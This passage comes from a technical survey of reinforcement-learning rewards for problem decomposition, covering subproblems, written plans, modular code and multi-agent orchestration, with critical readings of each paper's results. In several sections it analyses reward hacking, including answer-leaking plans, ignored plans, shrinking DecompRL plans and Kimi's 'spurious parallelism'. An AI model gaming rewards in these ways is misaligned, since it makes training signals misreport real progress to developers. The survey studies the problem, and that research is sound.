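| 4 | 9, 264, 267 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

The outcome reward would provide no signal from this group. But the mean reward for the first subproblem is 0.75, so the three correct answers each get an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75.

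Rollout 4 gets no credit for its correct answer of 264 because its first answer was wrong. This rule stops a model from earning rewards for later answers that don't build on earlier ones. But it can also deny credit for sound work, for example if rollout 4 found 264 by a method that didn't need the first answer.

More generally, if the model solves a subproblem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts provides a signal at that position with probability

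$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With four rollouts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 4% for a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries, and 68% for a subproblem it solves three times in four. Jiang and colleagues build on this to prove that the advantage of subproblems over the outcome reward grows as the original problem gets harder, as long as the model solves the earlier subproblems neither too rarely nor too often. The theorem is about the strength of the training signal, and doesn't show that learning from it helps the model solve the original problem.

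SCRL trains with and without subproblems because the model gets only the original problem at test time. Of every eight rollouts, four include the subproblems in the prompt. The other four use the original problem alone and receive the ordinary outcome reward.

Jiang and colleagues trained three models on 1,024 hard competition problems and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was higher with SCRL than with GRPO for all three models. It was 35.0% versus 30.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 38.3% versus 36.4% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16.4% versus 15.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

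They also varied the reward while training the 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average over five of the benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 40.3% |
| Subproblems in the prompt, only the last answer rewarded | 43.9% |
| Every subproblem rewarded, regardless of earlier mistakes | 41.9% |
| Every subproblem rewarded up to the first mistake (SCRL) | 44.2% |

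Putting the subproblems in the prompt therefore accounts for 3.6 of the 3.9 points gained. Rewarding the answers to them added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. When the reward ignored earlier mistakes, it lowered accuracy by 2 points. In this experiment, the subproblems seem to have worked mainly as hints. The comparison hardly supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that effective training needs a separate signal for each subproblem.

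The gain didn't come from more questions alone. Accuracy was 41.2% with GRPO on 4,096 hard problems and 41.7% when each subproblem was a separate question. This is a useful check on LADDER's approach, since training on isolated easier problems helped here by only 1.4 points.

It's also doubtful that SCRL taught the model to solve many problems it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts. On the three hardest benchmarks, the untrained model solved an average of 40.5% of problems at least once in 64 attempts. The average was 36.8% after training with GRPO and 41.4% after training with SCRL.

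Separate credit may matter more in longer tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) applies it to models that act over many turns. The largest gain over the ordinary reward, 11.5 points, came on ScienceWorld, where a model has to navigate, handle objects and follow procedures over 30 turns. On HotpotQA and DeepResearch, which are shorter tasks with few intermediate steps, the method's advantage estimates reverted to those of the ordinary reward.

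### Rewarding the choice of simplification

All of these rewards would be the same if a person had written the simpler problems. Training a model to find good simplifications requires a reward that depends on their quality.

One way is to split the work between a proposer, which writes practice problems, and a solver, which trains on them. The obvious reward for the proposer is how often the solver gets its problems right, but this only measures easiness. SOAR (2026) instead rewards the proposer for the solver's measured improvement. If $H$ is a set of hard problems, such a reward can be written as

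$$r_{\text{proposer}} = \text{accuracy on } H \text{ after practice} - \text{accuracy on } H \text{ before}$$

Suppose the solver correctly answers 2% of hard problems like the counting problem. One proposer asks how many integers from 1 to 10 are odd. The solver always answers this correctly, but practicing on it doesn't change its accuracy on the hard problems. Another proposer asks how many integers from 1 to 30 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The solver answers this correctly 40% of the time, and practicing on it raises its accuracy on the hard problems to 10%. If the reward is the solver's accuracy on the proposed question, the first proposer gets 1 and the second gets 0.4. If the reward is the solver's gain in accuracy on the hard problems, they get 0 and 0.08.

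The improvement reward takes a lot of compute, because each score requires a round of training and two rounds of testing. It is also noisy. With 100 test attempts before training and 100 after, the standard error of the 8-point improvement would be about 3 points. A proposer with access to the problems in $H$ could also earn the reward by copying them into the practice set, so the score should come from problems the proposer has not had access to.

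*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses a test of whether easier problems are useful that takes less compute because it requires no training. A language model reads a verified solution to a hard problem and writes two or three easier problems that teach the necessary skills, with worked solutions. In the "effectivity test", a model reads these examples and then attempts the hard problem. However, a subproblem that gave away the answer would probably pass.

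A third option is to reward the model for using a simplification in its own solution. Qasim and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.3 for including the solution of a simpler derivative in the reasoning, 0.2 for naming the right calculus rule, and 0.1 for each correct intermediate step. The first bonus raised accuracy by 0.4 points and all three together raised it by 1.0, while ordering the problems by difficulty raised it by 9.4. The models had already practised on the simpler derivatives, which may have left little for the first bonus to add. The bonuses also didn't require a correct final answer, so a wrong answer could earn as much as a correct one.

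### How simplification can go wrong

A variant can be so easy that it teaches nothing. In the Integration Bee experiment, Simonds and Yoshiyama found that third-level variants were trivial, so they stopped at two levels and asked for 30% of the variants to be as hard as their parents. GRPO partly protects against trivial problems, since the model learns nothing from a problem once every rollout succeeds. The risk is greater when a proposer is rewarded for easiness, because it would learn to write only trivial problems. Problems that are useful at first can also become trivial as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* finds that easy tasks matter early in training but that developers need to phase them out.

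A simpler problem can also leave out whatever made the original hard. The last integral in the LADDER example, of $1/x^2$, no longer involves an arctangent. If we simplified the counting problem by asking only about divisibility by 2, there would be no overlaps between multiples of different divisors to count. VERIFY-RL's second condition addresses this by requiring the subproblem's solution to appear in the parent problem's solution.

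Even then, combining the pieces may be the hard part. In VERIFY-RL, the most common error after training (8 of 21 mistakes) was differentiating the outer function but forgetting to multiply by the derivative of the inner one. The simpler problem teaches the model to find that inner derivative, but not to multiply by it. Simonds and Yoshiyama similarly found that their model still struggled with integrals that combine several techniques. To guard against this, SCRL makes the original problem the last subproblem, so the model always practises the combination too.

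Subproblems can also leak answers. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a ball bounces inside a triangle. The first subproblem is to find how many times it bounces before reaching a corner whose coordinates are given in terms of $a$ and $b$. The second begins with the answer to the first, $2(a+b) - 3$. Since the model sees all the subproblems at once, it can copy this formula without working anything out. In their instructions, Jiang and colleagues ask for self-contained questions, which may encourage such leaks, because a question that restates an earlier result can stand on its own. In the rollouts without subproblems, the model practises without the leaked information, which limits the damage.

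The formula in this example also appears to be wrong for the coordinates given. For $a = b = 2$, the ball bounces 3 times, but the formula gives 5. If the answer key contains the same formula, a model that derives the correct count gets no credit for any of the four answers, while one that copies the formula can keep earning rewards. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written subproblem can block credit for later progress, which is partly why they limited the sequence to four.

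Both SCRL and *MagicBeanStalk* depend on an existing solution to the hard problem. Jiang and colleagues showed that the model writing the subproblems doesn't have to be strong. With a 4-billion-parameter model in place of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy was 43.0% instead of 44.2%. But both models worked from a reference solution, so this doesn't show that either could break down an unsolved problem.

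VERIFY-RL replaces the reference solution with the rules of calculus, which restricts it to problems that have such rules. LADDER needs only a way to check answers, but its training depends on the checker being reliable. In early versions, models returned trivial answers such as the integration symbol, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject them.

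## Rewarding the plan written before the solution

Unlike most simplified problems, a plan has no answer that a program can check. Developers therefore score it indirectly, either by comparing it with a reference plan or by seeing what happens when a model carries it out.

Rewarding a model just for writing a plan would probably not help. In *Plan Then Action*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed that the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often wrote unreliable plans, and that poor plans could make its answers worse. Its answers improved when it was given plans from OpenAI's stronger model o1.

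Two bad plans for the counting problem are useful for testing a scoring rule. The first proposes counting blocks of 30, but the solution uses inclusion-exclusion instead, so the plan contributed nothing, however well it reads. The second contains all the arithmetic and ends with 266, so the solution only has to copy the number. Rewarding it would teach the model to move its calculations from the solution into the plan.

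### Resemblance to a reference plan

In *PLAN-TUNING* (2025), researchers at Google and Arizona State University reward a model for writing plans like those of a larger one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote five plans for each training problem. The researchers kept only plans that a verifier rated at least 80 on a scale up to 100 and that led to the right answer. During reinforcement learning, Gemini compares the new plan with the reference, and the total reward is

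$$r = 2c + q$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the similarity of the two plans, from 0 (no shared approach) to 1 (nearly identical).

A wrong answer therefore scores at most 1, and a right answer scores at least 2. But when all four answers in a group are wrong, GRPO's update depends only on similarity.

They trained two small models on GSM8K, with and without the plan reward. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on two harder sets of competition problems.

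| Model | Test | GRPO | GRPO with plan reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | GSM8K | 19.9% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | OlympiadBench | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | AIME | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 84.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | OlympiadBench | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 17.7% | 15.2% |

The weaker model gained much more, and the stronger one got worse on AIME. The larger gains that *PLAN-TUNING* reports, such as 12% on AIME, come mostly from supervised training, in which bigger models learned to reproduce the reference plans. Even Gemma's gain on GSM8K may come more from a stronger model's information than from rewarding plans. Training Gemma to imitate the same reference plans, then applying GRPO with only the outcome reward, would have helped to separate these two effects.

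The similarity scorer compares the model's plan with the reference plan and doesn't check the solution, so it would give the ignored plan full marks if that plan matched the reference. It handles the plan that contains the answer better. Gemini wrote the reference plans under instructions not to solve the problem, so adding the arithmetic shouldn't raise the similarity and might lower it.

A more basic difficulty is that a problem can have several good plans. If the reference plan is to count blocks of 30, a plan to use inclusion-exclusion would score close to zero, although both methods work.

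Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*, use a program instead of a language model to make the comparison. Their planner receives a request and a list of software tools, and draws a graph in which each node is a tool and each arrow shows that one tool needs the output of another. (Such a plan also divides the task into modules.) The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -10 & \text{if the plan is malformed or contains a cycle} \\ -2 & \text{if parts of the graph are disconnected} \\ 5\,F_1 + 5\,m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

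where $m$ is 1 if the graph matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. $F_1$ combines the share of the plan's arrows that are in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's arrows that are in the plan (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference has four arrows, and the planner draws four, three of them correct. Precision and recall are both 0.75, so the reward is 3.75. Correcting the incorrect arrow raises it to 10. There is no outcome reward, because training never runs the tools.

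Wei and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 reference plans, then applied GRPO with this reward. On 500 hard requests, the share of exact matches rose from 29.5% to 31.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 24.1% to 25.9% for the 4-billion one and from 21.3% to 21.8% for the 1.7-billion one. They did not test the reward with individual terms removed, so it's unclear which terms mattered.

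The $F_1$ scores give little support to Wei and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning improves how the planner connects its tools. On the hard requests, the score for arrows between tools rose from 0.657 to 0.659 for the largest model and fell from 0.627 to 0.621 for the middle one. The largest model's precision rose and its recall fell, which suggests that it included arrows more selectively after training.

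Exact matching is also a weak test of whether a plan works. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference plans, yet it matched them on only 8.2% of hard requests when Wei and colleagues tested it as a planner. Differences in the prompt may explain part of this. But if a model so rarely reproduces its own plans, many of the mismatches are probably reasonable alternatives, and some of the benefit of training probably comes from learning the conventions of one set of reference plans.

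To see whether the plans worked, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o carry them out on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. GPT-4o completed 59.8% of the tasks with plans from the largest trained model. GPT-4 completed 48.2% when it chose one action at a time and 70.3% when it could search through alternatives. Wei and colleagues did not run this test with plans from the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the plan reward helped.

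This reward cannot detect an ignored plan either, since the plans are not executed during training. It guards well against plans that contain the answer, because a graph of tools has no place for one. Its weakness is that the large penalties can make a minimal plan score higher than an ambitious one. A planner that attempts a full graph, gets it malformed 30% of the time and otherwise earns 5 averages 0.5, less than the 1 earned by a planner that always draws a tiny valid graph with an $F_1$ of 0.2. Wei and colleagues dropped their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, because its training was unstable. They suggest that models of this size may learn a low-effort policy that only avoids the penalties.

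### Success when the plan is carried out

Dou and colleagues need no reference plan during reinforcement learning. In their method, PTA-GRPO, the model writes several plans for a problem and then several solutions from each plan. If $c_{i,k}$ is 1 when solution $k$ from plan $i$ is correct, the plan's estimated success rate over $z$ solutions is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{z}\sum_{k=1}^{z} c_{i,k}$$

They convert these success rates into scores that add up to 1 across the plans for a problem, and add half of the plan's score to the reward of each of its solutions:

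$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad r_{i,k} = c_{i,k} + 0.5\,p_i + \text{format}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores favour the best plan. The format term includes 0.2 for putting the plan, reasoning and answer in the required sections, plus a bonus for being close in length to the shortest correct response.

Dou and colleagues used four plans with three solutions each. Here is how this might look for the counting problem at a temperature of 1.

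| Plan | Correct solutions | Plan score | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, then round down | 3 of 3 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Count blocks of 30 | 2 of 3 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Inclusion-exclusion | 1 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| List every integer | 0 of 3 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The best score goes to the plan with the unjustified rounding, as it would under other value estimates.

PTA-GRPO's plan reward also can't help when every solution fails, because all four plans then get the same score. Subproblem rewards were designed for that case.

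Even without the bonus, the outcome reward reinforces plans with an above-average success rate, because the three solutions from a plan share its text and training adds up their advantages on the plan's tokens. The bonus strengthens this effect. It also applies to the solutions themselves, so a wrong solution from a good plan is penalised less than one from a bad plan.

Perhaps surprisingly, then, the bonus made a large difference. Dou and colleagues used 10,000 worked examples to teach each model to write plans, then trained it on 60,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, two years of AIME and the easier AMC competition.

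| Model | GRPO | PTA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.1% | 85.0% |

Removing the plan reward but keeping the rest of the method lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 58.5% to 54.6%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. For this model, writing plans seems to have been useless after reinforcement learning unless the reward depended on their quality. Removing the format term lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

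The result is sensitive to the weight on the plan score. Accuracy was 58.0% with a weight of 0.3, 56.3% with 0.7 and 55.0% with 0.9, which is hardly better than GRPO. The main results use a weight of 0.5, which did best on these same benchmarks, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Dou and colleagues report the ablation only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the gain on Qwen3-8B was just half a point.

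They also prove an upper bound on the error rate that falls as the plan reward rises, under an assumption about how the model's wrong answers are distributed. The bound adds little to the case for the reward, since the reward already estimates how often a plan leads to a correct answer.

### What the sampling costs

Grading a plan normally takes extra computation, because the program has to generate solutions solely for that purpose. PTA-GRPO avoids this by also training the model on those solutions. It generates 12 rollouts per problem, as the GRPO baseline does, and training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took 44.9 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 44.7 hours for GRPO.

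The saving has two drawbacks. The model tries only four plans per problem, whereas GRPO would make twelve independent attempts, and three solutions per plan give only a rough estimate of the plan's value. Suppose one plan works 60% of the time and another 40%. With three solutions each, the worse plan scores higher about 18% of the time and ties about 28% of the time. For a plan that works half the time, reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take about 100 solutions.

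Accuracy was 52.7% with one solution per plan, 56.3% with two and 58.5% with three. Better estimates may explain the improvement, but if the number of plans stayed at four, the model also had more rollouts to learn from.

PTA-GRPO handles the two bad plans less well than its results might suggest. If the solutions ignore their plans, the plans' success rates differ only by luck, so the bonus rewards lucky plans and puts no lasting pressure on the model to use its plans. A plan that contains the right answer scores very well because all three solutions can copy 266, while a sound outline may get only two out of three because of an arithmetic slip. The plans in the worked examples given to the model contain no calculations, but the reward doesn't penalize adding them.

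### Improvement over having no plan

Rewarding a plan by the model's success rate credits it for problems that the model would have solved anyway. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing performance with and without the plan. It trains a separate planner, EAGLET, to advise executors, which are models that act step by step in a simulated environment. The executors are frozen, so training changes only the planner.

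For each executor, the reward is

$$R = g\,(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the executor completes more of the task with the plan than without it, and 0 otherwise. The executor takes $m$ steps with the plan and $n$ without, so a plan earns more if it also saves steps. Si and colleagues add the rewards from two executors, a novice (Llama 3.1 8B) and an expert (the same model after reinforcement learning on the tasks), plus 1 for the correct format.

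With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, the step term can become very large. If an executor fails after 30 steps without a plan and succeeds in 10 with one, the reward is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. If it succeeds in 15 steps, the reward is about 15. A single quick success can therefore dominate a group of plans. Setting $\alpha$ to zero lowered the average score on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by less than a point and made runs about one step longer.

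EAGLET's plans helped every executor that Si and colleagues tested. The average score across household tasks, science experiments and online shopping rose from 39.5 to 59.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 75.5 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1 and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. These gains include the effect of supervised training on plans from DeepSeek-V3.1. To isolate the effect of the reward, Si and colleagues compared planners on ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

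| Source of the plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 itself | 79.5 |
| EAGLET, supervised training only | 79.6 |
| Reward for the novice's completion rate | 81.5 |
| Reward for the novice's improvement | 82.7 |
| Reward for the expert's improvement | 80.0 |
| Reward for both executors' improvement | 84.0 |

Reinforcement learning with the full reward therefore added 4.4 points to supervised training. Only a small part of this gain clearly comes from measuring improvement instead of success. With the novice alone, that change added 1.2 points, or about three of the 274 test tasks, which could be chance. Including the expert added another 1.3 points.

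Using the expert alone to judge plans worked poorly. Si and colleagues explain that its reward was sparse and that a capable executor can succeed despite a bad plan. The second reason would apply if the reward were simply for success, but their formula gives nothing to a plan for a task the expert already completes. Sparse reward is therefore the more likely explanation, and the problem would get worse as executors improve.

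This comparison takes more computation than PTA-GRPO's. Si and colleagues sample eight plans per task, which requires 16 runs with a plan and at least two without, each with up to 30 steps on ALFWorld. They report an eightfold reduction in training because the planner needed about 50 iterations, compared with about 400 for training an executor directly. However, the expert in their reward is an executor that was itself trained directly for 400 iterations, so the method saves training only for developers who already have such a model.

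Rewarding a plan by how much it improves the executor's results is the best defence so far against plans that the solution doesn't use. The executor would do about as well without such a plan, so on average the plan earns about zero reward. Individual scores are still noisy. If an executor succeeds half the time regardless of the plan, then in one out of four comparisons it will fail without the plan and succeed with it, and the useless plan will be rewarded.

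The defence doesn't cover a plan that contains the answer. On a mathematics problem, giving the executor the answer would produce the largest possible improvement. In ALFWorld, the nearest equivalent is a plan that states where each object is. EAGLET sees only the instruction, not the room, but it could memorise the rooms used in training. Memorisation probably isn't the main source of its gains, because GPT-4.1 improved more in new rooms (from 72.4 to 83.6) than in familiar ones (78.6 to 84.3).

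One possible remedy is to remove results from a plan before passing it on. Another is to withhold the bonus if a model can find the answer in the plan. Neither would show whether a solution depends on its plan, which is part of the wider question of whether written reasoning produces the answer.

### Whether a good plan suits every model

Rewarding resemblance assumes that a plan that works for one solver will help another. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a similar assumption with SPARKLE, a set of 2,564 mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 wrote a plan for each problem by outlining the main steps of its reference solution, and graduate students checked the plans. The researchers then compared models with and without these plans.

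The plans lowered the accuracy of the base model, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, on four of five benchmarks. They improved it only on GSM8K, where they stopped the model from attempting several calculations at once. After reinforcement learning with rewards for the answer and its format, the model did about as well or slightly better with the plans on every benchmark except AIME 2024, where they lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 47.9%.

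Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to form their own strategies, which a human plan can disrupt. Sometimes the model wrote working Python code without a plan, but when given one it followed the steps and overlooked special cases. The evidence from AIME is slight, since with eight attempts at each of 30 problems, the drop amounts to six attempts out of 240. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning made the model better at coping with plans from elsewhere, even though no part of the reward depended on plans.

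They also found that the trained model solved 50.4% of the AIME problems but answered every subproblem correctly for only 17.5% of them. They conclude that training should concentrate on high-level strategy rather than detailed subproblems. Requiring every subproblem to be correct is too strict a test to support that. A model that answered each of five independent subproblems correctly 70% of the time would get all five right only 17% of the time. The plans in SPARKLE were also all outlines, so the experiment can't show whether more detailed plans would have done more harm.

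SPARKLE's results are still a reason to prefer scoring a plan by how well it works. Valid plans made the base model worse on most benchmarks, but a similarity reward would have pushed the model towards such plans. PTA-GRPO would have scored them low, because it measures the success of the model that has to use the plan. EAGLET's scores come from two executors, although its plans also helped models that weren't used in its training.

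## Rewarding solutions built from separate parts

A plan can also divide a solution into modules, each written by a separate model call. If one module is wrong, a program can swap it for another version and keep the rest. Some developers reward a model for dividing its work this way, while others reward only the final result and let training determine how the model divides the work.

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026), developed mostly at Meta, trains a model to write programs as sets of independent functions. A complete program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for being modular.

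### Writing functions separately and recombining them

Suppose we turn the counting problem into a programming task: given any $n$, count the integers from 1 to $n$ that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. One copy of the model writes a plan, which names each function, gives the types of its inputs and outputs, and describes what it does. The plan might contain three functions:

- `full_blocks(n)` returns the number of complete blocks of 30 up to $n$.
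- `count_range(a, b)` counts the suitable integers from $a$ to $b$, including both ends.
- `count_up_to(n)` uses the other two functions to find the answer.

Another copy of the model then writes several versions of each function. In each call, the model gets the problem and the plan but not the code for the other functions, which it may assume work as described. Finally, a program tests every combination that uses one version of each function.

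With four versions of each function, this takes 13 model calls (one for the plan and 12 for the functions) and gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 programs. If the model wrote complete programs instead, 13 calls would give only 13 programs. Separately written functions may fit together badly, so each program is less likely to work. The method relies on the larger number of programs to make up for this.

### Credit for each version of a function

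The tests score whole programs, but training needs an advantage for each version of each function. DecompRL compares the results of all the programs with the results of those that leave a particular version out. In its simplest form, using plain averages, the advantage is

$$A = \text{pass rate of all programs} - \text{pass rate of programs without this version}$$

Suppose one version of `count_up_to`, two versions of `count_range` and all four versions of `full_blocks` are correct, and a program passes exactly when all its functions are correct. Then 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 of the 64 programs pass, a rate of 0.125. Removing any one version leaves 48 programs.

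| Version | Programs that pass without it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| `count_up_to`, correct | 0 of 48 | 0.125 |
| `count_up_to`, wrong | 8 of 48 | −0.042 |
| `count_range`, correct | 4 of 48 | 0.042 |
| `count_range`, wrong | 8 of 48 | −0.042 |
| `full_blocks`, any version | 6 of 48 | 0 |

The only correct version of `count_up_to` earns the most because no program passes without it. The versions of `full_blocks` earn nothing because they are all equally good, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed. More generally, if $m$ of the $k$ versions of a function are correct and the overall pass rate is $P$, each correct version has an advantage of

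$$A = P\,\frac{k-m}{m(k-1)}$$

This is proportional to $P$, so it is zero when no program passes. If all four versions of `count_up_to` were wrong, the correct versions of `count_range` would get no credit. Recombination therefore makes groups without a training signal rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Rewarding each solved subproblem would still provide a signal in this case, but it would need a separate test for each function.

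The model also writes eight plans for each problem. A plan's advantage comes from comparing all the programs for the problem with those from the other seven plans.

In practice, Decugis and colleagues replace the plain average, because their aim is for at least one program to pass. They combine the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ of $N$ programs into

$$f = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\beta}\right)$$

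For large $\beta$ this approaches the average, and for small $\beta$ it approaches the maximum. With the maximum itself, a version would have an advantage only if every passing program used it, so most versions would have none. The researchers chose $\beta$ = 0.07 when training the model Qwen 2.5 7B to write plans. In the example, that setting would give the correct version of `count_up_to` an advantage of about 0.85 and each correct version of `count_range` about 0.03. The ratio between these advantages rises from 3 to about 30, so training concentrates on the function that is hardest to get right.

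Training uses about 15,000 competitive programming problems. The copy that writes plans trains first while the other copy stays fixed, and then they switch. Plans have up to six functions with eight versions each, which allows up to 262,144 combinations, so the program tests a random 512. When Decugis and colleagues trained both copies at the same time, the outputs lost variety. In separate tests on Llama 3.1 8B, skipping the function-writing training did not lower performance, which suggests that better plans were the main benefit.

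### Results at small and large budgets

The researchers compared methods by how many of 279 LiveCodeBench problems Qwen 2.5 7B solved within a given number of generated tokens. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's programs passed the hidden tests. "Pass@8" is a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

| Tokens per problem | Untrained | GRPO | Pass@8 | DecompRL |
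|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

At 5,000 tokens, DecompRL solves far fewer problems than GRPO, because a single plan with all its functions takes about 4,000 tokens. It overtakes GRPO at around 50,000 tokens. At 500,000, it solves about 11 more problems than GRPO and about six more than pass@8.

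The methods had equal token budgets, but DecompRL could test far more programs. With 500,000 tokens, GRPO's model can write about 900 programs. DecompRL's model can write about 125 plans, and Decugis and colleagues tested up to 4,096 programs per plan, for a total of up to roughly half a million. That is reasonable if testing takes little compute, but it also creates many more chances for a wrong program to pass an incomplete set of tests.

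Running tests can also take a lot of computing time. DecompRL needs about 4,000 tokens to produce 512 programs per problem in training, while ordinary sampling needs 198,000. Yet total computing time fell only from about 14,000 to 11,900 seconds, because most of it was spent running the programs. The time saving is larger on systems with few GPUs and many CPUs.

Decugis and colleagues see DecompRL as a way to solve very hard problems so that developers could then train an ordinary model on the solutions. They leave that training to future work, and they don't recommend DecompRL as a replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning.

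### Why the plans got smaller

The number of functions per plan fell during training, which Decugis and colleagues describe as a form of reward hacking. A plan with a single function is just ordinary programming, so the method would lose its purpose if the decline continued.

That seems a little harsh, since the reward didn't depend on the number of functions. Merging two functions removes one place where independently written code can disagree. If this raises the share of programs that pass, training on the outcome reward will reinforce it. The disadvantage of merging appears mainly when there are many plans per problem. Among versions of Llama 3.1 8B that did equally well with 10 plans per problem, those that wrote larger plans improved more when the number rose to 100.

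The researchers found that bonuses based on the size of the plan led to reward hacking, which is a problem for the obvious remedy, a bonus for each function. They also considered changing $\beta$, but they write in one passage that a lower value makes plans shrink faster and in another that it delays the shrinkage.

A plan with many functions isn't necessarily modular. Decugis and colleagues show a six-function plan from a trained Qwen model for finding the smallest number that is at least $n$ and has only ones in binary. The top-level function, as sketched, calls only two of the others, and one of the rest is described as a placeholder "for any additional logic". The leave-one-out method gives an unused function an advantage of about zero, so training doesn't directly push the model to remove it.

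The plan also contains an error, because it finds the smallest power of two greater than or equal to $n$ and subtracts 1. For $n = 4$ this gives 3, but the right answer is 7. Decugis and colleagues report that the plan led to correct programs, so either the tests included no powers of two or the programs didn't follow the plan exactly. Testing the whole program can therefore reward a faulty plan when the code corrects the error.

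### Rewards for dividing work among agents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes a model that is rewarded for dividing work. The model can act as an orchestrator, splitting a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. The sub-agents are also language models, but training changes only the orchestrator. If both were learning, it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad division of the task or from bad work on one of the parts. DecompRL trains its two copies in turn for the same reason.

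In Kimi's own description of the method, the reward has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

The performance term $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, and the parallelism term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Without the parallelism term, training tends to end in "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. This collapse resembles the shrinking plans in DecompRL.

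An orchestrator can exploit the parallelism term by starting many sub-agents that do nothing useful, a form of reward hacking that Kimi calls spurious parallelism. The completion term $r_{\text{finish}}$ is meant to prevent this by rewarding completed subtasks. But an orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks. As a further protection, the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training.

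The Kimi Team also counts critical steps instead of total steps. At each stage, the critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Splitting a 12-step job evenly among three sub-agents gives 4 critical steps, not counting the orchestrator's, while splitting it into parts of 10, 1 and 1 gives 10 and so saves little time.

The Kimi Team reports that, on tasks that require wide searches, a swarm of agents was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the F1 score for individual items from 72.8% to 79.0%. This comparison shows the benefit of using a swarm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the two bonuses. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats the company's figures on the scale of its swarms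 as claims that nobody has independently reproduced.

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence on orchestrators in *SwarmBench*. They tested ten models on 400 tasks of eight kinds, including downloading files, solving mathematics problems and writing long surveys. The orchestrator had to delegate all the work to sub-agents from a fixed pool of models. They measured the average number of sub-agents running at once and the speedup over running the same work one piece at a time.

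Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but gained no more speed than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most speed with only a moderate number. The number of parallel sub-agents is therefore a poor measure of how well an orchestrator divides work, and a reward based on it would sometimes favour the slower of two ways to divide the work. A reward based on critical steps is closer to what developers want.

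Kimi K2.5 also came ninth of the ten models in average score, at 32.8%, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence against Moonshot's rewards, because the models differ in many other ways and the test did not use Kimi's own system for running agents. But it suggests that learning to start many sub-agents is not enough to do well. A language model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Scores were lowest overall for combining the results, which Kimi's two bonuses don't directly reward.

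### Testing whether a part is needed

A more demanding reward would credit a part only if the result depends on it. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named DecompRL, does this for fact-checking. Its model receives a claim and a document, asks a series of questions about the claim, answers them from the document, and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim.

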